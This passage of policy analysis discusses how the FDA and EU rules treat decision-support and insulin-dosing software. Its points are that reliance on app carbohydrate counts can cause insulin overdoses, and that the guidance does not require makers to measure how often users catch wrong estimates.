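The policy excludes products intended to provide outputs for treatment decisions such as medication doses, but people don't always use an app as its maker intends. In the survey by Housni and colleagues, 57 people used apps to help count carbohydrates, and the most popular was MyFitnessPal, a general nutrition app, with 17 users. Since nearly all the respondents based their insulin on carbohydrate counts, some of those 17 were probably using its figures for their doses. An error that is harmless in one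 user's food diary can therefore lead another user to take too much insulin.

Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, a calculator that gives patients their insulin dose is a medical device because it advises a patient and the decision is urgent. Software that diagnoses a rash from a photo is a device whether a patient or a doctor uses it, because it analyses a medical image. A phone picture counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose.

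For software that advises professionals and isn't a medical device, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of what information the software uses, how the developer tested it and where it may perform poorly. The FDA also recommends that the software tell the professional about missing or unexpected data. It warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent.

A clinician's review can therefore affect how the FDA regulates a product. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with one recommended diagnosis, if a professional is meant to review, revise and finalise the draft. This gives the maker a reason to include a review step even if that step catches few errors.

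For proof that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, the guidance says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how many wrong recommendations professionals should catch.

Makers of insulin-dosing software may still have to study how people use it, because EU and US regulators consider mistakes in use when they assess medical devices. But a study can test whether patients find the "Confirm" button and understand the dose without ever including a wrong carbohydrate estimate. Neither Article 14 nor the two FDA guidance documents specifically require makers to measure how often users catch wrong estimates.
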